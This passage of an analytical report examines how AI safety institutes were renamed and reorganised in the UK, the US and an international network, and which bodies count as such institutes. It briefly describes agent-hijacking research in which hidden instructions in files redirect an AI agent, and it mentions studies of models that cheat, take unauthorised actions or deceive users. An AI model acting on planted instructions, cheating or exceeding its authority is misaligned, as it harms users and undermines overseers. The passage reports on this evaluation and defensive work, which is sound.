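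The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle pointed to other work in the same department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination. His letter warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that nobody yet knew how large those risks were. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* incorrectly reported that the institute would stop focusing on "the risks of AI" as well as on bias and freedom of speech.

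Ministers insisted that little had changed. In a written statement to Parliament titled "AI Security Institute", Kyle said the name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, agreed that the focus had been on security from the start. This plausibly describes where most of the effort went, but it doesn't quite match the original mandate, because the founding paper of 2023 had listed bias among the subjects for early tests. Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change", which is consistent with giving up bias only if the institute had been doing little about it.

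The institute's publications since then mostly support Kyle. It has studied weapons and cyberattacks, as one would expect from its name, but also emotional dependence on chatbots, which isn't a crime or a threat to the state. Its reports on models that cheat and on unauthorised actions by its own agents are more about controlling AI than defending against criminals.

The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", without mentioning security. When Britain renamed the institute, it removed one topic from the mandate and added a crime team. The institute has since worked on a wider range of risks than its name implies.

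### Three American mandates

The American renaming of June 2025 came with a larger change on paper. In late May, the planned name still included "safety". Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on 29 May that an early draft of the press release gave the agency largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead.

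Lutnick justified the change in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* by saying that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would nonetheless make sure commercial systems met national security standards. Carvao (2025), a commentator at Harvard's Kennedy School, called this language somewhat contradictory. The complaint was also odd because the institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone.

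The earlier mandate was a strategic vision that Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, released in May 2024. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists its three goals and two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The 2025 mandate has an opening sentence and six clauses. The table matches the parts of the two mandates by subject.

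| Subject | Vision of May 2024 | CAISI mission of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science of AI safety | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research |
| Guidance | Develop and spread the practices of AI safety | Write guidelines on the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards |
| Testing | Address the lack of standard metrics and the weakness of testing methods | Make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests for risks to national security |
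| Other US agencies | Improve limited national coordination | Develop and run tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| Rival countries | – | Compare American and adversary systems, track the adoption of foreign ones, and look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Improve coordination, and bring safety institutes together in a network | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and ensure American dominance of international standards |

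The 2025 mandate kept testing and was more specific about it. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The Bletchley Declaration had singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and the 2025 mandate keeps only the first two.

The clauses about rivals were new, and so was the job of resisting foreign regulation. That job is hard to reconcile with the center's place in the Network, because one of its partners there, the EU AI Office, enforces the sort of rules that Lutnick probably had in mind. The center can work with the Office on how to measure a model's hacking ability, but under its mandate it must also oppose what the Office might do with the result.

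The science of AI safety was no longer a goal, and the word "safety" doesn't occur in any of the six clauses. The vision had treated safety as something that good AI depends on, whereas Lutnick presented standards mainly as a limit on innovators. The international goal changed most, from the institute helping countries coordinate in 2024 to its successor helping the United States win in 2025.

### "Super intelligence"

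The center was renamed a second time because of a government-wide change in terminology, not because of its work. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*, the new term better captures the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump had argued at the United Nations a week before the order that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and had then put two alternatives to a vote on social media. The order mentions no other consultation.

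Agencies complied quickly. NIST last edited *Super intelligence* (2017), its general page about AI, the day after Trump signed. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST kept the center's six clauses in the same order and made two edits. It replaced "AI" with "SI" throughout, and it changed the center's partner on standards from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory to "NIST staff".

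The center still deals with ordinary chatbots, although in AI research "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people. The order defines super intelligence as whatever American law already calls artificial intelligence, and it exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. But as Stanciuc notes, the order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to advise on whether it should replace the one in the statute. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, the center's mandate would change as well as its name, and it might have to argue about which models it was allowed to test.

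### The Network follows

The Network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, added that people who don't trust AI won't adopt it, an argument much like the one ministers had made for renaming the British institute.

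None of this explains why the network dropped "safety" from its name, which MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) put in its headline. A likely reason, though this is a guess, is that both founding institutes had already dropped the word, and the American government would have been uncomfortable in a group named after something it had just abolished. Other members didn't share the discomfort. Australia had announced a new AI Safety Institute the month before, and Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore still use the name.

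The new name suits the membership better. The old one implied that every member had a safety institute, which was untrue of Kenya when it joined and debatable for the EU. The new one describes an activity, measurement, that a regulator or a university centre can do just as well. The change also makes membership even less useful as a test of what counts as an AI safety institute, because the Network no longer calls itself a group of them.

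Its work has changed little. The guidance that the members finished in July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), is about measurement, in line with the name, and the evaluations it describes include familiar safety research. Examples are uplift studies and propensity evaluations, the latter of which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its user.

NIST treats the renamed bodies as the same bodies. Its *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* credits CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024, although the name CAISI dates from seven months later.

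### Did the testing carry on, or did the attention move?

MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed the American change of 2025 as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson's group wanted Congress to give the center more resources and authority, so it had a reason to stress continuity. But a good deal of evidence supports its view.

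The clearest example is the center's research on agent hijacking, which continued and improved after the name changed. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in something an agent will read. The institute published its first experiments in January 2025, while it still had "safety" in its name. In a March presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) reported that the center had since built a copy of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and developed a system that keeps mutating its attacks and selecting the ones that work. The system measures how much effort it takes to break a model, because testing with a fixed set of attacks tends to overstate how well models resist an attacker who adapts.

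The center kept its access to models too. By March 2026, its agreements with developers let it share results with them in confidence and waived the terms of service so that its staff could try to break the models' safeguards. It also chaired a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks, whose members included the NSA, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health.

The center has even done safety work beyond its written mandate. The 2025 text doesn't name loss of control among its risks, though the words "such as" show that the list isn't exhaustive. In October 2026 the center co-wrote the ten practices for control incidents. A month later, NIST published the center's draft on measuring uplift, using the newest name.

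A defender of the new names can add that they may have kept the work going. The administration distrusted the word "safety" but took the threat of cyberattacks seriously. In June 2026 President Trump, whose commerce secretary had complained about regulation, signed an order asking developers for early access to their most capable models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes it as expanding federal oversight of advanced AI, with a focus on cybersecurity. Officials probably could not have persuaded this White House to make the same request in the name of AI safety. An institute that kept its old name could plausibly have lost its budget, though nobody can check this.

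Carvao reads the American change quite differently. A month after the announcement, Carvao argued that it marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The mandate supports this, and so does the March presentation, in which NIST listed the center's five focus areas:

- support the spread of AI through the American economy
- shape the international environment to favour the adoption of American AI
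- track strategic competition with China
- support the secure deployment of American AI
- protect American AI from adversaries

Only the fourth item on the list has much to do with protecting the public, and even that one is about deployment. The projects on the same slides fit the list. The center tested how far DeepSeek's models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. It planned guidelines to help developers prevent distillation (training a cheaper model on a better one's answers) and evaluation projects to lower the barriers to using AI in health care, education and finance. A 2024 safety institute might also have taken an interest in hospitals, but it would probably have started with the risks.

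In its AI Action Plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the agency's AI Risk Management Framework. That framework belongs to NIST as a whole, so this didn't change the center's own mandate, but it shows which harms the government wanted its measurement agency to stop discussing.

In Britain the worry has been about links with the armed forces. AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, saw the partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. It warned that such systems have security weaknesses. The evidence for such a shift is weaker. In Kyle's account, the two bodies work together to assess what advanced models can do in science with both peaceful and military uses. That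 is testing rather than deployment. A tester with close military partners might become reluctant to criticise the systems those partners buy, but nothing AISI has published suggests this has happened.

Much of this disagreement comes from treating the daily work and the mandate as the same thing. Carson is right that the testing continued, and Carvao is right that the American government now wants it for different reasons. Those reasons matter when the center has to choose what to work on, because an institute with a small budget that spends a month comparing Chinese and American models has less time for other work. Since June 2026, the only model assessment the center is known to have published is of a Chinese model.

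The harms most likely to be missed are those that involve no attacker or weapons, such as discrimination, false information or bad advice to vulnerable people. The renamings are not wholly to blame, since the institutes never focused mainly on such harms. Britain at least says which other programmes deal with bias. But a programme that supports new ways of reducing bias can't test a frontier model before release, as AISI can.

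The British institute is still an AI safety institute. It is a governmental, technical body that works on severe risks from the most capable models, including risks from the models themselves. The US center is a less clear case, because a focus on safety is one of the three traits in Araujo and colleagues' definition, and safety now competes with several other aims in the center's mandate. It still qualifies because it tests for dangerous capabilities and works on control incidents. If it dropped that work and kept only the comparisons with China and the promotion of American AI, it would still be a government-backed body staffed by people who test advanced models, but its job would be closer to economic intelligence.

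## Cases at the edge of the category

The US center became a borderline case because its government gave it new aims, but other bodies have been borderline from the start. Several belong to the Network but bear little resemblance to the British institute, while others do work similar to the institute's and are not members.

Four traits help distinguish these bodies: whether a body belongs to a government, whether it works on the safety of advanced AI, whether it tests models, and whether it represents its country in the Network. Regulatory power doesn't help because, as far as anyone has reported, none of them can enforce rules on developers.

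### Singapore's institute is two organisations

According to Singapore AISI's *About Us*, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University is the designated institute and leads the research. Its partner, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which oversees media and communications, develops policy, works with other countries' institutes and does some of the technical work.

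IMDA and the National Research Foundation fund the centre under a grant that began in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They wanted the centre to develop "trust technologies", give businesses a safe place to experiment with sharing data, and train 100 researchers. None of these aims is specific to frontier models. IMDA's *Redefining AI safety* (2026) also lists the centre and the institute as separate parts of Singapore's system, although according to the institute's own site, the centre is the institute.

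In 2024 Araujo and colleagues had too little information to tell whether the centre had really become a body like the first three. Its work since then makes that question easier to answer. It has led much of the Network's joint testing, translated local safety benchmarks with Japan's institute, and studied with Canada's whether AI judges score consistently across languages. It has a public testing tool called Moonshot and runs workshops and red-teaming challenges for its neighbours. It also studies emotional dependence on AI and "cognitive offloading", the habit of letting a machine do one's thinking.

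The doubts about Singapore mostly concern its centre's formal status. The centre belongs to a university and has a wider remit than AI safety, but it has done more testing than some institutes that governments created specifically for AI safety.

### France, Canada and South Korea

France's INESIA, founded in January 2025, is funded by the state and brings together existing public bodies, including Inria and LNE. It works under the national security secretariat, which coordinates defence and security policy for the prime minister. Araujo and colleagues had instead guessed that France might start a second wave of institutes more interested in innovation, since it had turned the AI Safety Summit into an "AI Action Summit".

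INESIA took part in the Network's joint tests, and in July 2026 it published advice for evaluators who are short of time, computing or staff. The advice, as AISI summarises it, is to work out which decision the test should inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests to see whether anything deserves a closer look. INESIA has all four traits, although it depends on testers from its partner organisations.

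Canada's government founded and funds its institute, and runs part of the institute's research through CIFAR, which supports scientists at universities. This arrangement works well for research but may be less suited to testing a model at short notice, because academics normally choose their own questions. Canada also has no documented model runs in the three joint exercises. The institute does some evaluation work, though, such as its study with Singapore of AI judges.

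In a 2026 paper for the Network, the Canadian institute also argues that evaluators should share as much as they can about a test's purpose and method, and withhold only what would help an attacker or spoil the test, such as chemical weapons questions or working jailbreaks. The paper is a useful contribution to common practice, though the institute has published little testing of its own.

South Korea's institute is the easiest of the three to classify, and nobody seems to have argued that it isn't an AI safety institute. According to CSIS, it is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded research organisation. Singapore's arrangement is similar, except that it is divided between a university and an agency. The Korean institute has tested models in the Network's joint exercises and with Singapore.

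### Australia and Kenya joined first

Australia had belonged to the Network for a year when its industry minister, Tim Ayres, announced an institute on 25 November 2025. The government committed funding and planned to open the institute in early 2026. Australia had already taken part in the joint exercises, and some Australian office must have run models before the institute existed, because Kenya and Canada are the only members with no documented model runs. Seah and colleagues allow for this by describing the participants as institutes and "government mandated offices".

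Australia had something like an institute before the minister announced one, if the test is function rather than official designation. The functional test seems more informative, because an announcement doesn't give anyone the skills to run a model. However, an office that helps in one exercise may have no budget or staff for the next.

The job advertisements for Australia's new institute, which hey.paris quotes, cover chemical and biological misuse, cyber capabilities, loss of control and attempts to influence public opinion. The British institute has the same frontier focus. hey.paris questions whether this focus makes sense for a country with no frontier developer, because a test in Canberra would usually come after the model's release and would be "less prevention than documentation". It suggests that Australia find a niche, such as how models handle Indigenous names and regional accents.

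This is good advice, but the objection is a little too strong. The British institute also tests mostly American and Chinese models, and anyone can test an open-weight model as soon as it is released. Australia does lack leverage over developers who keep their weights private.

Kenya's domestic body is much harder to identify. Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, represented the country at the Network's launch in November 2024, according to Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. An envoy's office is part of government but is not a laboratory. But by 2025 the Network's documents credited a "Kenya AI Safety Institute", and its staff are among the co-authors of the report on the third exercise. It is unclear who founded this institute, who funds it and where its staff work.

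It may be based at an AI centre at JKUAT, a public university near Nairobi. JKUAT calls the centre Kenya's national AI hub and says that Thigo officially established it in December 2025. That was five months after the Network published the third exercise, so the centre probably didn't design the scam tasks, though it could take over the role. The "global AI network" that JKUAT says it has joined is a separate, UN-supported group of centres that train people to use and build AI.

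Thigo has been involved throughout. In September 2026 he said that Kenya was working with other countries, including Australia and the UK, on a declaration about AI safety (Capital FM, *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative*, 2026). Protecting children is a particular concern. Kenya clearly has a spokesperson and people who can write a good test, but it's less clear that it has an organisation that would survive a change of envoy.

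### Outside the Network: India, China, Germany and Italy

Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued for an Indian institute in June 2024. India had signed the Bletchley Declaration and joined the Seoul summit's ministerial statement, and safety was already one of the pillars of its national AI programme. They expected companies to support the idea, partly because national testing capacity could help prevent burdensome regulation. In January 2025 the government announced an institute, which it planned as a hub working with universities and other research bodies.

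India therefore has a designated, government-backed institute, which Kenya and Australia lacked when they joined. Its weaker trait may be focus. Araujo and colleagues noted that Indian discussions centred on AI's effects on health, education and agriculture, rather than the frontier risks discussed at the Bletchley summit. India is still not a member of the Network and has no vote on its common practice, although in February 2026 NIST expected members to continue discussing that practice at the AI Impact Summit in India (NIST, 2026).

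China has produced two candidates. The first was the Chinese AI Safety Network, a group of research organisations that some analysts in 2024 treated as an institute. Araujo and colleagues were sceptical because they found little government involvement and a website in English but not Chinese. They also couldn't tell whether the group had contributed anything to the projects on its site, or whether its members would have done that work anyway. The network looks more like a way to introduce Chinese researchers to foreigners than a government body.

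The second is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a consortium that China presented in early 2025 as its counterpart to the institutes. It is stronger on designation, since Chinese representatives use it to meet foreign institutes, but weaker on belonging to government, because it has no clear official status. Because it is a consortium, it is also hard to tell its own work from its members' work. If the Chinese government named it in a law or gave it a budget, that would remove most of the doubt.

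But China's absence from the Network has little to do with these details. Adan and colleagues attribute it to rivalry, and above all to American concern about how China might misuse AI, so even a perfectly designed Chinese institute would have met the same resistance.

Signing the founding text wasn't enough to get a separate seat either. Germany and Italy both signed the Seoul Statement, but they take part only through the EU, which the AI Office represents. France is also in the EU but has its own seat. Neither the US government nor the Network seems to have explained the difference. Kore and Dhawan listed Germany in 2025 among the countries where new institutes were emerging, so a separate German seat may come up again.

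### Two bodies that do related work under other names

The National Security Agency announced its AI Security Center in September 2023, about a month before the American and British institutes. The agency wanted it to promote the secure use of AI in national security systems and the defence industry. It now appears under the name Super Intelligence Security Center on the ten practices for control incidents that NIST, NSA and CISA jointly published in October 2026. The NSA funds it from a largely secret budget.

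The center is governmental and surely technical, and it writes guidance on dangerous agents with a body that everyone counts as an institute. Its parent agency also helps write the government's classified tests of cyber capability. Most of the center's work is hidden, so outsiders find it hard to tell whether it tests models itself or how far its work extends beyond security. If they could see more, it might well qualify as an institute based on what it does.

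That would give the United States two institutes, which is fine because a country can have several laboratories that do the same kind of work. By designating one, a government tells other governments which to contact, and the US government has chosen the center at NIST.

Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British funding agency ARIA, is further from being an AI safety institute. It pays outside scientists to look for mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely. It doesn't test developers' models before release or represent Britain abroad. If the research succeeds, it could improve safety more than a great many tests would, but funding new methods is a different job from a safety institute's.

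The table brings the cases together. "Unclear" means that public information doesn't settle the point.

| Body | Belongs to government | Works on the safety of advanced AI | Tests models | Represents its country in the Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | University centre with a government partner | Yes, among other subjects | Yes | Yes |
| France's INESIA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
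| Canada's institute | Yes | Yes | Some work with Singapore | Yes |
| South Korea's institute | Inside a state-funded research organisation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia's institute | Yes | Yes | Another office did before it opened | Yes |
| Kenya's institute | Apparently, but its home is unclear | Yes | Writes tasks, no documented runs | Yes |
| India's institute | Yes | Yes, broadly understood | Unclear | No |
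| China AI Safety and Development Association | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Chinese AI Safety Network | Little involvement | Yes | Unclear | No |
| NSA's security center | Yes | Mainly security | Unclear | No |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Only the last column separates the Network's members from the other bodies, so the admission rule can't be worked out from the other columns. India's institute belongs more clearly to its government than Singapore's does, and Kenya's has no more documented model runs than the bodies outside the Network.

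### How a country gets in

The first members joined by invitation. The United States, the Network's first chair, drew up the list for the 2024 meeting. Its announcement called the ten "initial" members, which Adan and colleagues read as a hint that more would follow, but none had joined by July 2026.

The Network doesn't appear to have published criteria for admission. CSIS found in 2024 that it worked by default through consensus, or by letting members opt in to what they liked. If admission also needs consensus, any member can block an applicant without giving a reason. NIST wrote that the US center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. That's normal for a government body, but it means applicants need political support as well as good scientists.

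CSIS saw a case for admitting more countries to the Network, because AI risks cross borders and developing countries might notice dangers that the current members and their companies miss. It also warned that a bigger group would be slower and could find it harder to agree. As a compromise, it proposed that the Network ask applicants to show some capacity, and that it partner with larger forums such as the OECD and the G20 so that countries without a specialist body could still be heard.

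### What a member gets

The methods are mostly public. India's institute can read the 2026 guidance on evaluation and download Inspect or Moonshot without needing permission. But members also gain practice that is harder for outsiders to get. The Korean and Singaporean study of data leaks, for example, came out of a joint exercise, and an institute that only reads the final report misses that practice.

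Confidential information matters less than one might expect, because the Network was probably never a good place to share it. Adan and colleagues advised against giving the whole group early access to unreleased models, because some members had weaker cybersecurity and a leak could help someone copy a dangerous system. Companies also prefer to deal with one government at a time, and might hand over less if they knew the results would be shared with other governments. Adan and colleagues thought it might be best to share methods for tests related to national security only between institutes whose countries already exchange intelligence.

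They thought other information was safe to share, such as how a country set up its institute, which models it thinks worth testing, what software it uses and what it counts as an incident. They also wanted members to share some test results, so that an institute without access to a model could still learn how dangerous the model was. A newcomer would gain a lot from this, though it could get much of the same information through informal contact.

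Governments still get access to models through separate agreements with companies. In 2026 IMDA signed an agreement with Microsoft that covers joint research on AI agents and multilingual safety. According to TechNode Global, Singapore's institute will also help explore a framework for trusted access to frontier models. A government outside the Network could sign a similar agreement if a company considered it worthwhile.

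Members of the Network probably benefit most from having a say in what counts as good practice. CSIS made this case to an American audience in 2024, arguing that the United States had good reason to take part because the EU AI Office might draw on the Network's work when setting expectations for developers, most of them American. The argument is stronger for a country that has no large AI companies and will mostly use models that others have tested.

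The choice of languages is a small example. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the Network's report on its multilingual exercise, examines nine languages in detail: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Kiswahili is the only African language among them, and Kenya's institute is the only African participant. Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese are missing, although each has hundreds of millions of speakers.

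The exercise included Telugu and Farsi even though India and Iran aren't members, so a language can be tested even if its government isn't one. But the exercise also required definitions of acceptable and unacceptable answers, and no Indian institute helped write them for Telugu. An answer about religion or caste that seems harmless to a tester abroad may not seem so to someone in Hyderabad.

### Would tiers help?

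Adan and colleagues proposed tiers of core members, associates and observers, which fit the real cases only moderately well. A core member needs an established institute "or equivalent". Canada would qualify easily and could vote, despite its short record of testing. Australia might have been an associate until late 2025, although one of its offices was already running models. Kenya would probably also have been an associate, without the equal standing it has now. India could already ask for core status.

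The top tier depends on having a body, but the Network needs people who can do the work. CSIS's idea that influence should follow contributions handles these cases better, and it would also let a member's influence change as the member does. Adan and colleagues suggested a small secretariat with permanent seats for the most developed institutes, which in 2024 were the British and American ones. A permanent seat would have been awkward to take back after the US center's troubles in 2026.

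The proposed temporary working groups look more useful than the tiers. Each group would form around one project, such as a new test or a guide to reducing one risk, and could include outsiders. If the cooperation went badly, it would end with the project, but success would give members evidence about the outsiders that no list of criteria could provide.

This might even work for China. Adan and colleagues pointed out that Britain invited Chinese officials to only some of the Bletchley meetings, and named institutions that could join as observers without the Chinese government. Two of these are the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has built a benchmark that covers assistance with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and CAICT, a ministry think tank that runs its own evaluation platform. Relations between Washington and Beijing would have to allow it, and an American center with a mandate to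 look for backdoors in Chinese models seems an unlikely host.

### The complaint about rich countries

The first institutes all came from rich countries, and Kenya is still the only member that isn't rich. Kore and Dhawan argue that this raises doubts about how universal the resulting safety standards can be. They think leaders with mostly technical backgrounds add to the problem, because such leaders may overlook harms that depend on culture and local conditions. They also warn that poorer members could become token members if they lack money and expertise.

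Some of the concentration has an innocent explanation, since institutes are expensive and the first two countries to found them also had leading developers to test. Location hardly matters for some dangers, because a model that helps someone work with a virus in London will also help in Lagos. The complaint is stronger where local knowledge changes the result. For example, whether a scam message is convincing in Nairobi may depend on how people there send money.

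*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* gives reasons to doubt that more seats would solve the problem. It distinguishes *design authority*, the power to decide what a test covers and how to score it, from *infrastructure authority*, which is control of what the test runs on, including computing, data, money and access to the model. An evaluator with only design authority can plan a test but needs someone else's permission to run or repeat it.

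The paper applies this to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. African researchers often supplied data, knowledge of languages and test questions, while institutions elsewhere controlled the computing and the scoring rules. Where Africans led the design but didn't control the infrastructure, they achieved partial independence at most. Lack of equipment is part of the explanation. The paper cites a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing power.

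But the paper also covers the Network's joint exercises, where most participants are rich, and finds much the same division. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, and others contributed within a framework the leaders had set. This suggests that how members organise shared testing matters, as well as how much money each one has. The evidence is limited, since twelve well-documented projects may not be typical, and a published report doesn't record everything an institute did.

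Kenya's role has nonetheless grown, from annotating data at first to designing tasks by the third exercise. That is progress, but the paper still classes the role as "extractive collaboration", a harsh name for an arrangement in which one side supplies content and the other controls the test. The natural next step would be for Kenya to lead part of the next exercise, with the computing and model access to run it and the right to publish the results. Adan and colleagues proposed a joint fund that could pay for this. Members can evidently raise money when they want to, since NIST reported more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content at the Network's launch.

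Poorer countries could also share an institute. Adan and colleagues thought it might be wasteful for every country to build one just to join, and suggested regional bodies instead. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* proposes an agenda for the continent's AI council to develop its own safety expertise. Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* reports that Eswatini launched a centre in October 2026 that aims to make African businesses less dependent on external assessments.

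Governments that the Network leaves out can also turn to China. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with the UN secretary-general present. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) gives the organisation's aim as beneficial, safe and fair AI. WAICO is a diplomatic organisation with a much broader purpose than measuring models, so it doesn't replace the Network's technical work. But Ethiopia is a founding member of WAICO, whereas the country would first have to find out how to apply to the Network.
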